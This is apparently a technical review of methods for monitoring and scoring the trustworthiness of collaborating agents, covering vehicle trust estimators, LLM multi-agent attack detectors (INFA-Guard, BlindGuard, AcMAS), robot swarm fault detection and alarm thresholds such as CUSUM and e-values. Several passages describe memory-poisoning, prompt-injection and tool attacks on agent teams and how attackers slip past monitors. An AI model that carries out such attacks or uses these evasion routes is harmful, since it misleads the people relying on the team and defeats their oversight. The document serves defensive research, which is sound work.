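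At those rates, a misbehaving vehicle sends about 33 reports on average before the broker removes it. If it could return under a new identity each time, it could continue indefinitely by registering again about every 33 reports. The broker would also keep removing honest vehicles by mistake, with about 14% removed after 450 reports. The defence relies on an honest broker and on permanent identities that are hard to replace. Such identities are easier to arrange for cars than for software agents, which their owners can easily copy and register again.

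### One lie among many true reports

A single score for each collaborator can hide a targeted lie. Suppose a car reports 20 objects to its neighbours in every video frame, one of which doesn't exist. After ten frames, it has made 190 true reports and 10 false ones, so its Beta score is 0.95. Watching for longer doesn't help, because true reports accumulate 19 times as fast as false ones. A separate score for the invented object would be 1 ÷ 12, or 0.08.

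*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to collaborative perception, in which vehicles share what their sensors detect. Its trust estimator, SABER, keeps a separate score for each suspicious pair of agent and object, as follows.

1. SABER calculates a general trust score for each agent from all the objects it reports, using an earlier estimator called MATE.

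2. It screens each agent's reports about each nearby object for repeated contradictions, such as leaving out a car that others can see. Only pairs with persistent contradictions go on to the next step.

3. It estimates from the other agents' reports how likely the object is to exist. The agent under assessment has no influence on this estimate.

4. It updates a Beta score for the pair. If the others give the object a 90% chance of existing and the agent leaves it out, the agent's consistency is 0.1. The update has more weight when the others' evidence is strong, and none when they are evenly divided. Contradictions found during screening also count.

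5. It caps the agent's trust at the lowest score among its suspicious pairs, and flags the agent if its trust falls below 0.1.

A pair leaves this closer assessment once the agent's reports about the object have consistently agreed with the others'.

Liu and colleagues tested SABER on 688 attack cases in simulated driving scenes with three to five agents. The attacker behaved honestly for ten frames and then lied for ten. The results below are for cases where agents shared lists of objects and the attacker lied about only one object.

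| Attack | SABER: detection | SABER: false alarms | MATE: detection | MATE: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a real object | 90% | 3.5% | 97% | 14.5% |
| Inventing an object | 100% | 5.6% | 11% | 10.1% |

MATE did little better than guessing when the attacker invented an object. Quadrupling its penalties raised detection to 36%, but also raised false alarms to 32%. SABER detected fewer attackers when agents shared processed sensor data instead of object lists. It caught 86% to 88% of attackers that used the stronger of two general techniques, and 49% to 56% of those that used the weaker one, which often failed to change the target report.

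The separate scores explain only part of the improvement. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with one shared score per agent, detection fell from 90% to 69% for hidden objects and from 100% to 75% for invented ones. Detection fell further, to 6% and 0%, when they let the suspect's own reports influence the reference. These comparisons kept the threshold at 0.1, which may not suit the altered versions. But when they chose a new threshold for each version and required at least 90% detection, the full design still had the fewest false alarms.

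SABER needs time to detect an attacker. At the fixed threshold of 0.1, the detection rate was 1.24% when the attacker invented an object for five frames and 27% when it did so for seven. The scores already separated attackers from honest agents after five frames, with an AUC of 0.948, so much of the problem was that the attackers' scores had not yet fallen to the threshold. An attacker can also spread its lies over several objects so that no single pair accumulates enough evidence.

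With only one honest observer, SABER may be unable to tell which of two agents is lying. Liu and colleagues exclude attackers that falsely claim an object is outside their field of view. They also didn't test an attacker with a long honest record, because they reset every trust history after 30 frames. SABER should handle such an attacker well, since each pair's score starts with a fixed amount of prior evidence, however long the agent has behaved honestly.

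A software team could apply the same idea to a code reviewer that approves everything from one contributor. If someone checks a sample of reviews, scoring the reviewer separately for each contributor would reveal failures that an overall score dilutes. However, the lowest of many scores will often be low by chance. With 20 contributors and five checked reviews each, an honest reviewer with a 5% failure rate has a 37% chance of scoring 0.57 or less for at least one contributor, so it helps to screen for persistent failures before using the lowest score.

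### How language models trust one another

The evaluator may itself be a language model that decides how closely to check its teammates. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this with a game in which checking costs money.

Four agents have to escape from a room by entering a four-part password. Each agent solves one arithmetic puzzle to get one part. For each of the other puzzles, it can see who has endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to check a puzzle, or enter a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the agent that entered it. If nobody enters a password, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins.

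Three of the agents are copies of the model under test. The fourth is a scripted partner, and Chen controls when its answers are wrong. The models can only infer the partner's mistakes from conflicting endorsements or from the death of a teammate who entered a wrong password.

Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. This comparison separates trust based on experience from a model's general caution. The table gives the average number of checks per game by all three copies.

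| Model snapshot | No memory | Always reliable partner | Change | One failure, in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | −73% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | −58% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | −85% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | −76% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | −41% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | −8% | 5.2 |

Four of the six snapshots cut their checking by roughly 60–85% when the partner was always right. The samples are small, with five runs per snapshot for the reliable partner, ten for each pattern of failures, and at least 50 separate games without memory. Those four reductions are statistically significant, but Chen treats differences between models as descriptive only. The paper is inconsistent about whether the smaller reduction for GPT-5.4-mini is significant.

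These totals include checks of every teammate, so they measure trust in the team as well as in the partner. Sonnet aimed 24% of its checks at the partner both without memory and with a reliable partner, so its checks of the partner fell in the same proportion as its checks of the other teammates. It also checked as little when the partner failed in the first game as when the partner never failed. Sonnet's drop in checking may therefore come more from experience of the game than from the partner's record.

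The partner's record clearly affected some of the other models. After the early failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked more than four times as often as it did with a reliable partner. Gemini and GPT-5.1 also concentrated their checks on the partner that had failed, with GPT-5.1 aiming 48% of its checks at that partner, up from 7% without memory. Opus also checked more often, but spread its checks over the whole team.

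Chen found that trust recovered more slowly after a failure than it formed with a reliable partner. A clean record reduced checking within a few games, but after an early failure most snapshots were still checking above that reduced level when the 11-game run ended. Chen doesn't give a rate of recovery, and compares the pattern to people's tendency to weigh bad impressions more than good ones. The Beta score would produce a similar delay even without that tendency, because a partner with one failure needs ten successes to reach a score of 0.85, while a partner with a clean record needs about five.

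The effect of the failures' timing is harder to explain by counting. When the partner failed in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at that partner, compared with 24% when the failures came in games one and five. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. A lifetime Beta score would be the same in both cases, and a score with forgetting would be slightly lower when the failures were spread out, because one of them was more recent. Chen suggests that the models remember events as a short narrative, and that two failures in a row fit the story of an unreliable partner better than two isolated ones.

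The evidence for this is mixed. When the two consecutive failures came in games four and five, Opus directed only 27% of its checks at the partner, less than when the failures were spread out. Early failures also changed where the two Claude models directed their checks much more than how many checks they made. Opus averaged 2.2 checks per game after two early failures and 2.3 after spread-out ones, and Sonnet averaged 2.1 in both cases.

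Constant checking did not help in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and had the lowest score in every condition, while GPT-5.1 had the highest. In the games with failures, 99% of Gemini's deaths happened because nobody entered a password. These results depend on the game's harsh penalty for delay, and the puzzles were simple arithmetic.

But an evaluator that stops checking also stops collecting the outcomes that would reveal a later change. With a reliable partner, the three copies of GPT-5.1 together made 0.42 checks per game and aimed 14% of them at the partner, so they checked the partner about once every 17 games. If the partner then started giving wrong answers, the team would probably find out only when a member entered a wrong password and died.

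## Finding which agent in a team has changed

In a team, one agent's wrong answer becomes another agent's input. An evaluator that compares each agent's behaviour with a trusted record of that agent may therefore find that several have changed, even if only one is faulty. It needs to find out which agent changed first before it stops trusting any of them.

*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan et al., 2026) gives an example with three agents in a chain. The team must name the country where the writer of the novel behind the film *The Lord of the Rings* was born. The first agent names J. R. R. Tolkien, the second looks up his birthplace, Bloemfontein, and the third works out that Bloemfontein is in South Africa. An attacker then adds a false note to the second agent's memory that Tolkien was born in England. The second agent passes on "England", the third confirms that England is a country, and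 the team gives the wrong answer.

The second and third agents have both drifted, since their answers differ from those in the clean run. But the third agent is not at fault, because it would have handled any birthplace the same way. An evaluator that saw only the final answer would probably blame the third agent.

If the evaluator stored the messages from the clean run, it can resend them to test each agent separately. For example, the third agent may still answer "South Africa" when sent "Bloemfontein". If the second agent answers "England" instead of "Bloemfontein" when sent Tolkien's name, the change is in the second agent or in something it reads. Each test needs to be repeated several times. The method is less reliable when agents talk for many rounds, because an agent that has accepted a false claim may remember it and repeat it during the test.

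### Attackers and the agents they mislead

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-Guard*, call an agent "infected" if no attacker controls it directly but its answer changes from sound to bad after it hears from the other agents. To measure the effect of infected agents, they let attackers operate for one round, then compared a defence that dealt only with the attackers to one that also dealt with infected agents. Under the first defence, the success of memory attacks after three rounds was 11% higher, and that of attacks through tools was 30% higher.

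Their detector treats the team as a graph, with agents as points and messages as arrows. It uses each agent's latest reply, the change since its previous reply and its average reply so far to estimate the probability that the agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. The system then applies the rule that an infected agent must have at least one neighbour that is an attacker or is also infected, so a trail of infected agents should lead back to an attacker. If the detector flags an infected agent with no suspicious neighbour, the system either clears the agent or rechecks its neighbours.

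The rule holds only if bad information spreads through the team's own messages. If two agents read the same poisoned document, or a provider changes the model behind both, there may be no path between them. The definition of infected also includes an honest agent that changes its mind and gets the answer wrong.

In randomly connected teams using GPT-4o-mini, INFA-Guard cut the share of agents giving bad answers after three rounds from 38% to 6% for memory attacks and from 68% to 2% for tool attacks. But it is trained on labelled examples of attackers and infected agents, which an evaluator who has only a trusted record would lack.

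### BlindGuard

*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses the same kind of graph and learns only from normal interactions.

1. An embedding model turns each agent's latest reply into a list of numbers.

2. For each agent, BlindGuard joins three lists: the agent's own embedding, the average for its neighbours and the average for the whole team.

3. A small neural network turns the joined list into a new embedding.

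4. BlindGuard calculates the average cosine similarity between this embedding and those of all the agents in the team. A low average means a high anomaly score.

5. It cuts the connections of the three agents with the highest scores.

The network needs examples of abnormal agents for training, so Miao and colleagues make artificial ones. They pick normal agents at random and add noise to each one's embedding. The noise has a random direction and 80% of the embedding's length. In hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so the altered embedding has a cosine similarity of about 0.78 with the original. The network learns to put normal agents close together and altered ones far away. A real attacker doesn't have to resemble these artificial outliers, and may change its reply much less.

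The tests covered three kinds of attack: misleading instructions in an agent's prompt, harmful instructions that reach it through a tool, and false information in its memory. They compared BlindGuard with G-Safeguard, an earlier detector trained on labelled attacks. The table gives the range of AUC across four team structures: a chain, a tree, a star with one central agent, and random connections.

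| Attack | BlindGuard | G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.60–0.86 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Tool attack | 0.80–0.94 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Memory attack | 0.73–0.89 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Memory attack, after training on data from the prompt-injection tests | 0.73–0.79 | 0.60–0.64 |

Labelled examples clearly help if the evaluator knows which attack to expect. BlindGuard did better in the last row, which is closer to the situation of an evaluator that doesn't know.

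Its training may improve detection only slightly. When Miao and colleagues skipped the second and third steps and compared the original embeddings directly, the AUC for memory attacks on multiple-choice questions fell by only 0.01 to 0.05. For prompt injection in randomly connected teams, the simpler version scored higher (0.78 against 0.75). An evaluator could therefore start by measuring how far each agent's reply is from the others' and add a trained network only if that isn't enough.

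BlindGuard can handle teams of any size or shape because it works with averages. It cut the share of agents giving bad answers after three rounds from 30% to 6% in teams of 20, and from 21% to 4% in teams of 50. However, every test had three attackers, so the larger teams had a smaller proportion of them. Miao and colleagues also don't report training the detector on one team structure and testing it on another, so its good results on all four structures don't establish how well it would work on a new one.

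BlindGuard's rule of flagging exactly three agents also relies on information that a real evaluator would lack. In a team with no attackers, it would always flag three honest agents. The researchers therefore also tried a fixed threshold, which made little difference in five of eight settings. But for memory attacks in star-shaped and randomly connected teams, the share of agents giving bad answers rose from about 9% to 15–16%.

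Some of BlindGuard's mistakes come from treating unusual replies as suspicious. On a question about the chance that a pupil would have to hand in his homework, it flagged honest agents that used an uncommon method or added assumptions. It missed attackers that stayed on topic and added plausible caveats, such as saying that the teacher's mood matters.

In another case, BlindGuard flagged the honest agent at the centre of a star network when the attacker was at the edge. Cutting off the central agent still stopped the attack because every message had to pass through it. A fall in successful attacks is therefore not by itself evidence that a detector finds the right agent.

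### AcMAS

Xu and colleagues' proposed system, AcMAS, reads a model's activations instead of its messages, so the evaluator needs either a model with published weights that it can run itself or a host willing to measure the activations.

For each reply, AcMAS takes the activations in the model's last layer at the last token. It scales these to a length of 1 and averages them over a set of normal runs to make the reference. It then calculates

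divergence = 1 − cosine similarity between the present activations and the reference

and flags the agent if the result is above 0.12. Agents that use the same model share one reference, so AcMAS compares an agent with normal reasoning in general, not with its own past. It needs no map of who talks to whom.

The attacks in the test imitated the style of ordinary material. For the question "do hertz measure pitch", for instance, the planted text describes pitch as complex and not determined by frequency alone. Xu and colleagues ran these attacks in synchronous teams, where all the agents reply in each round, and in asynchronous ones, where an agent starts work whenever its inputs are ready.

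| | Synchronous F1 | Asynchronous F1 | Asynchronous false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.94 | 0.93 | 5–7% |
| G-Safeguard | 0.72 | 0.43 | 45–50% |
| BlindGuard | 0.56 | 0.33 | 52–56% |

Xu and colleagues' headline comparison for asynchronous teams is 0.93 against 0.38, the average for the two older systems. Against the better of the two, the gap is 0.50. BlindGuard's AUC in these teams was 0.50 to 0.55, little better than guessing. Both older systems compare agents within a shared round, but asynchronous teams have no such rounds, and some agents may reply several times while others wait.

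AcMAS is sensitive to the kind of work in its reference. When Xu and colleagues built the reference from 100 runs on general-knowledge questions and then gave the agents tasks with tools, AcMAS flagged every honest agent. Adding 100 normal runs of the new work to the reference didn't reduce the false alarms, but adding 200 lowered the rate to 16% and adding 300 lowered it to 7%. Xu and colleagues suggest replacing the reference when the work changes, since a new one needs only 50 to 100 runs.

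### Isolating or restoring an agent

Cutting off the second agent in the Tolkien example stops the false claim, but the third agent then has no birthplace to work with and the team can't answer. AcMAS tries to restore the agent instead. It has the agent write its reply again while pushing the activations towards the reference:

new activations = old activations + λ × (reference − old activations)

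The strength of the push, λ, rises from 0 at a divergence of 0.12 to 1 at a divergence of 0.35. At a divergence of 0.20, for example, λ is about 0.35.

Xu and colleagues measured how often teams answered correctly under each defence.

| | Multiple-choice questions | School mathematics | Questions needing several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.9% | 82.8% | 62.1% |
| Attack, no defence | 16.1% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
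| G-Safeguard, isolating | 78.9% | 63.9% | 35.5% |
| BlindGuard, isolating | 73.5% | 58.1% | 33.2% |
| AcMAS, restoring | 98.6% | 81.3% | 61.9% |

The systems in this table differ in both how well they detect attacks and how they respond. To separate the two, Xu and colleagues kept AcMAS's detector and switched its response to isolation. On the multi-step questions, the share of tasks the team completed fell from 98% to 68%, and the attack success rate rose from 5% to 15%. A task counted as completed if the team produced a final answer, right or wrong.

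It is less clear how the correction recovers the right answer. At full strength, the formula replaces the agent's activations with an average over many normal runs, and that average contains nothing specific to Tolkien. The model may have learned his birthplace during training and may be falling back on that. If so, the method would help much less with an agent looking up a fact in a company's private files, where the poisoned note might be the only source.

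Restoring an agent also leaves the false note in its memory, so AcMAS has to catch the agent every time it uses the note, and one miss lets the claim through. If the agent can delete files or send money, one miss may be unacceptable, and isolation is safer. But restoring does less harm than isolation when the alarm is false. An honest agent just above the threshold receives only a slight push, and the extra reply takes about 0.2 seconds, whereas isolation removes all its work.

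How much isolating an agent harms a team depends on how the team divides its work. In Miao and colleagues' tests, all the agents answered the same question and the majority decided, so losing one mattered little. Without an attack, using BlindGuard changed the team's accuracy by less than two percentage points. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the team answered multi-step questions using five specialists and needed all of them.

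INFA-Guard replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of the agent it rates least suspicious, including that agent's role, memory and tools. For infected agents, it instead uses a language model to remove harmful content from their replies. Copying suits teams whose agents all have the same job. In the Tolkien chain, where the agents have different jobs, a copy of the first agent would name the author again and nobody would look up where he was born.

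### Robot swarms and a moving reference

AcMAS raised false alarms when the work changed, which is a weakness of any fixed reference. Comparing an agent with its peers can avoid this problem, because the peers' behaviour also changes with the work. Researchers in swarm robotics, where many simple robots cooperate without a central controller, have developed this idea in some detail. They look for faults because a partly failed robot that can still communicate may disrupt the whole group, as *Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms* notes.

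*Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* (Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, 2017) simulated 20 small robots that watch one another. Each robot describes its neighbours' behaviour with six yes-or-no features, which allow 64 possible patterns. The features include whether a neighbour is moving, whether it has others close by, and whether it turns when nobody is near. A model based on the immune system treats patterns that many robots share as normal and rare ones as abnormal. Each robot takes nine seconds to decide, and the swarm reaches a joint verdict once more than five robots have voted.

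No one tells the robots what normal behaviour is, so the whole swarm can change what it does with few false alarms. Tarapore and colleagues had all 20 robots switch from one behaviour to another and back, for example from gathering to spreading out. False alarms stayed at or below 1%, whether the robots switched together or one by one. When the researchers removed the resources the robots were collecting, the rate rose briefly to 3%.

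Detection depended on whether the fault visibly changed the robot's behaviour. For five of the seven faults, mostly broken motors and blocked sensors, the swarm identified the faulty robot 89% of the time on average when all the robots had the same job. For a robot whose proximity sensors always read zero, the figure was 55%. Such a robot can't avoid collisions, but in a tight group its neighbours moved out of its way, which hid the fault. This is the reverse of the Tolkien chain, where a neighbour's reaction made a healthy agent look faulty.

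The swarm also flagged healthy robots that were late to join the flock. In two runs, between one and five robots wandered for 40 to 120 seconds before they found it, while the others joined within 30 seconds. Their behaviour was unusual, but only because of where they had started. *Resilient robot teams* (2022), a review that also covers tests of this approach on physical robots, gives slippery ground and nearby obstacles as other harmless reasons for a robot to differ from its peers. In a software team, an agent with an unusually hard task could stand out in the same way.

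Robots can also compare a neighbour's behaviour with a simulation of what it should be doing. *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* describes this method, which is by Millard. The simulation can allow for a late start or an obstacle, and the other robots' behaviour can't distort it. But Tarapore and colleagues point out that the method requires knowing in advance what correct behaviour looks like, so it can't be used when the robots adapt as they go.

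### When most of the team changes

Peer comparison assumes that most peers are sound. Suppose BlindGuard scores a team of eight agents based on their similarity, which is 1 between agents of the same kind and 0.4 between an honest agent and a changed one. If three agents have changed, each has an average similarity to the team of (3 + 5 × 0.4) ÷ 8, or 0.63, while the honest agents average 0.78. BlindGuard correctly flags the three changed agents. If five have changed, the averages swap, and BlindGuard cuts off the three honest agents.

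AcMAS has some protection because its reference comes from earlier normal runs. In synchronous teams, though, it updates the reference after every round, giving 30% of the weight to agents it has just judged normal. After five rounds, the original reference has 17% of the weight, and any attackers that escaped detection have helped shape the rest. Xu and colleagues report that F1 stays above 0.90 with up to half of the agents compromised, and that performance falls beyond that.

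Comparing each agent with a fixed record of its own past behaviour would prevent the reversal, because the five changed agents would differ from their records and the three honest ones would not. But if the team had received a new kind of task, all eight would differ from their records, and neither the records nor the agents' agreement with one another would show whether the change was legitimate. The evaluator would have to check other evidence, such as the instructions the team received or a sample of its work.

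## Setting the threshold and adding up evidence over time

Every method of comparison produces a number, and the evaluator has to decide how much that number can change before the evaluator acts. This threshold sets the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. The evaluator can improve this trade-off by adding up evidence from many observations instead of judging each one alone.

### Detection against false alarms

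Suppose the software team has drift scores for ten days on which an engineer confirmed that the code reviewer's work was sound: 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.13. It also has scores for five days on which the engineer found serious faults: 0.07, 0.09, 0.12, 0.17 and 0.21. The two sets overlap, so no limit separates them perfectly.

| Alarm at or above | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
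|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.12 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.09 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.07 | 100% | 30% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for every possible limit, with the false-alarm rate along the bottom and the detection rate up the side. A useless score gives a diagonal line, because it flags sound and faulty days equally often. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.88 here, because the faulty day has the higher score in 44 of the 50 pairings of a faulty day with a sound one.

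The curve also helps in judging a monitor when only one pair of rates is known. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), a language model judging AI agents' actions caught 52.6% of the runs that broke safety rules and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe ones. Flagging runs at random at that rate would have caught 38.2% of the violations, so the judge was only 14 percentage points better than chance. When the judge could also see three steps of context, detection rose to 57.9% but false alarms rose to 47.1%, leaving it 11 points better than chance. The extra context made the judge flag more runs of both kinds but did not make it any better at telling them apart.

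### Most alarms are false when trouble is rare

Suppose 1% of time slots are bad, and a monitor flags 90% of bad slots and 5% of good ones. Out of 10,000 slots, 100 are bad and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 good slots. Only 90 of the 585 flagged slots, or about 15%, are bad.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to computer security. He illustrated it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the people who are sick.

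Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, and the monitor above shows why. If it caught every bad slot, the share of its alarms that were correct would rise only from 15% to 17%. If it still caught 90% of bad slots but wrongly flagged only 0.5% of good ones, that share would rise to 65%.

The evaluator rarely knows how common bad slots are. If the team has checked 100 slots and found nothing wrong, up to 3% of slots could still be bad, so the share of alarms that are correct could be anywhere from almost zero to 36%.

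### What each error costs

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. Let p be the probability that the collaborator is untrustworthy, given everything the evaluator has seen. If C_false is the cost of stopping a trustworthy collaborator and C_miss is the extra cost of carrying on with an untrustworthy one, the expected costs are

stopping: (1 − p) × C_false

carrying on: p × C_miss

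Stopping is cheaper when the first is smaller than the second, which is when

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

For example, suppose the team can pause the code reviewer for a day and have an engineer do its work for $400, while a day of bad reviews would cost $8,000. Pausing a sound reviewer wastes $400, and failing to pause a bad one costs $7,600 more than pausing it. The team should therefore pause the reviewer when p exceeds 400 ÷ 8,000, or 5%, so an alarm that is right 15% of the time is enough. If a wrongful stop cost as much as a miss, the threshold would be 50%, and the team should ignore a single such alarm.

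The evaluator can't compare a drift score with this limit directly, because the score is not a probability. For example, a similarity of 0.85 doesn't mean a 15% chance of trouble. To convert a score into a probability, the evaluator needs to know how common trouble is and how often sound and untrustworthy collaborators get each score.

### Where published thresholds come from

Few designs for baseline comparison base their limits on error rates or the consequences of errors. Zhu and Wang used ROC curves on 1,000 test records to choose the number of layers in their network, but they give no such basis for their limit of 0.85. A slightly higher limit would have caught the one anomaly they missed, but testing it on the same 30 slots wouldn't show whether it would work on new ones.

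Using the test data to choose a detector's threshold makes the detector look better than it is. Consider a score that is pure noise, tested on ten normal and ten anomalous slots. Its true accuracy is 50%, but a researcher who picks the threshold that works best on those slots will report an accuracy of 62% on average.

Rath's Agent Stability Index raises an alarm when three consecutive windows score below 0.75. This rule prevents more false alarms when the windows overlap less. If an unchanged agent has a 5% chance of a low score in any window and the windows don't overlap, three low scores in a row happen by chance about once in 8,000 tries. But if each 50-interaction window starts one interaction after the last, neighbouring windows share 49 interactions, so three low scores are hardly better evidence of a change than one.

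A limit that works for one model may also fail for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. One rule, which accumulated evidence, caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler rule caught 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also flagged 6 of the 12 conversations that had not drifted with Llama and 3 of the 12 with Gemma.

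### Calibrating on trusted records

A better method is to run the detector on trusted records that weren't used to build it, and count how often each possible threshold would raise a false alarm. The records have to be separate because a detector tends to score the records it was built from as unusually normal, as with the sendmail messages that scored zero against a record that already included them.

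Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, give a simple rule for this. If a limit would flag k out of n sound runs, it is acceptable when

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the false-alarm rate the evaluator will tolerate. The evaluator picks the most sensitive limit that passes. With 100 sound runs and a tolerance of 5%, that limit may flag four of them.

This rule keeps the false-alarm rate within 5% on average over all the sets of 100 runs the evaluator might have drawn, but a particular set can be misleading. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, use a stricter procedure that makes the evaluator, say, 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 5%. With the same 100 runs, the limit may then flag only one. The procedure needs at least

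n = log δ ÷ log(1 − α)

sound runs, where α is the tolerated false-alarm rate and δ the chance of exceeding it. That is 59 runs for a rate of 5% with 95% confidence, and 299 for a rate of 1%. With fewer runs, the procedure sets no limit and never raises an alarm.

Both methods use the most suspicious score in a run because the monitor checks after every step, and each check can raise a false alarm. Suppose Zhu and Wang's system wrongly flagged only one normal slot in 1,000. A task lasting 100 seconds has 200 slots, so it would have an 18% chance of being stopped by mistake. An evaluator should therefore calibrate such a system on the lowest similarity in each normal task rather than on individual slots.

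The calibration is valid only if later sound work resembles the records. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History* reports an extreme example, an experiment in which monitors were calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate and the best one detected only 6.7% of the real changes. The models' performance had been declining since the first turn of every conversation, so the monitors' baseline already included the decline.

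Yagubyan found that collaborators also differ in how much they vary when nothing is wrong. A shared similarity limit of 0.80 would be above the average similarity between two unchanged runs of Llama 3.3 70B, but GPT-4.1-mini could drift a long way before reaching it. Setting a separate limit for each collaborator solves this if there are enough records for each one.

Using a separate monitor for each kind of work can also help. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a fall in just one measure of quality on one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected a mild fall, however many answers it checked, while monitors for individual topics did.

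### CUSUM

Weak evidence can add up quickly. A single alarm in the base-rate example is right 15% of the time. If the monitor's errors in neighbouring slots were independent, two alarms in a row would be right 77% of the time, and three 98%.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard way to add it up. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. After each observation, the evaluator updates a running score:

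new score = max(0, old score + log(probability if changed ÷ probability if unchanged))

The logarithm is positive when the observation is more likely after a change than before it, and negative when it is less likely. For the code reviewer, suppose the normal failure rate is 5% and the team wants to detect a rise to 20%. Each failure adds log(0.20 ÷ 0.05) = 1.39 to the score, and each success adds log(0.80 ÷ 0.95) = −0.17. One failure brings the score to 1.39, three successes then lower it to 0.87, and two more failures raise it to 3.64.

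The score resets to zero whenever it would go negative. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a paper on radio signals, explains that a score that could go negative would take time to climb back after a change. Without the reset, the code reviewer's score would fall to about −94 over 1,000 tasks at the normal failure rate. If the failure rate then rose to 20%, the score would gain 0.14 per task on average and need about 670 tasks to return to zero. A lifetime reputation score reacts slowly to a change for the same reason.

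The team raises an alarm when the score reaches a limit. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) proves that the average time to a false alarm is at least e raised to the power of the limit. A limit of 6.91, the natural logarithm of 1,000, therefore guarantees an average of at least 1,000 tasks between false alarms. If a reviewer's failure rate has risen to 20%, the score grows by 0.14 per task and reaches this limit after about 49 tasks.

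The guarantee is very cautious. An exact calculation for these failure rates gives about 18,000 tasks between false alarms. A team that can accept one false alarm per 1,000 tasks could therefore use a much lower limit and detect the change about twice as fast.

| Limit | Average tasks between false alarms | Average tasks to detect a rise to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.15 | 1,100 | 27 |
| 5.00 | 2,600 | 33 |
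| 6.91 | 18,000 | 47 |

*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that guaranteeing only the average wait before a false alarm still allows many false alarms early on. With the limit of 4.15, the average wait is 1,100 tasks, but the reviewer still has roughly a 9% chance of a false alarm within its first 100.

CUSUM works best when the actual change matches the one it was set up to detect. Lorden and Moustakides showed that, when both assumed failure rates are correct, no method with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay. If the reviewer's failure rate rises to 10% instead of 20%, its score falls on average, because successes subtract more in total than failures add. The score then takes roughly 350 tasks to reach the limit of 6.91, and does so only through chance runs of failures.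 With these settings, the score falls on average at any failure rate below 11%. The team should therefore set the "changed" rate to the smallest increased failure rate it wants to detect.

### Moving averages

A moving average is simpler than CUSUM. For example, the team could count the failures in the last 50 tasks and raise an alarm at eight. The count normally averages 2.5 and reaches eight about once in 2,700 tasks. If the failure rate rises to 20%, the average count reaches eight in about 37 tasks. CUSUM with a limit of 5 has a similar false-alarm rate and takes 33 tasks, so the moving average is almost as good.

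The performance of a windowed count depends heavily on the window's length. With a window of 200 tasks and an alarm at 19 failures, false alarms are only slightly rarer, about one in 3,500 tasks, but the count takes 60 tasks to reach the limit. CUSUM doesn't need a window, because the reset discards old evidence once it no longer suggests a change. The last time the score stood at zero is also a rough estimate of when the change began, so the team can use it to decide which reviews to look at again.

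A forgetting factor, as used in reputation scores, makes a moving average whose weights fade gradually.

### Betting against the baseline

CUSUM has a known rate of false alarms, but it will always raise one if it runs long enough. E-values can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) explains e-values as bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

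Imagine that the team starts with $1 and bets on every task that the reviewer's failure rate has risen from 5% to 20%. The bet multiplies the money by 4 after a failure (0.20 ÷ 0.05) and by 0.84 after a success (0.80 ÷ 0.95). If the failure rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is

0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.84 = 1

so the bet is fair and the team can't expect to gain. If the rate has risen, the money tends to grow. An e-value is the amount the team holds. More precisely, it is any number that can't be negative and has an average of at most 1 when nothing has changed.

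Ville's inequality says that if nothing has changed, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the team raises an alarm when the money reaches $20, it has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it watches. It can therefore check the money after every task, stop early, or keep going when the evidence is unclear.

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when a team runs it once, at a time chosen in advance. If the team instead runs a fresh test every day, the chance of at least one false alarm in a fortnight is 51%, assuming the days are independent.

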